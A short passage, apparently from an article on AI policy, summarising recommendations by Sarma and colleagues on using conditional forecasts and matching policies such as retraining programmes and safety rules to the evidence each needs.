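Governments may have to act before anyone has such a record. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies, since an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular decision would change that chance. They also advise matching each policy to the evidence it needs. Retraining programmes can respond to job losses as they appear, but safety rules should respond to what AI can do, because a dangerous ability can cause harm before the technology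 is widely used.
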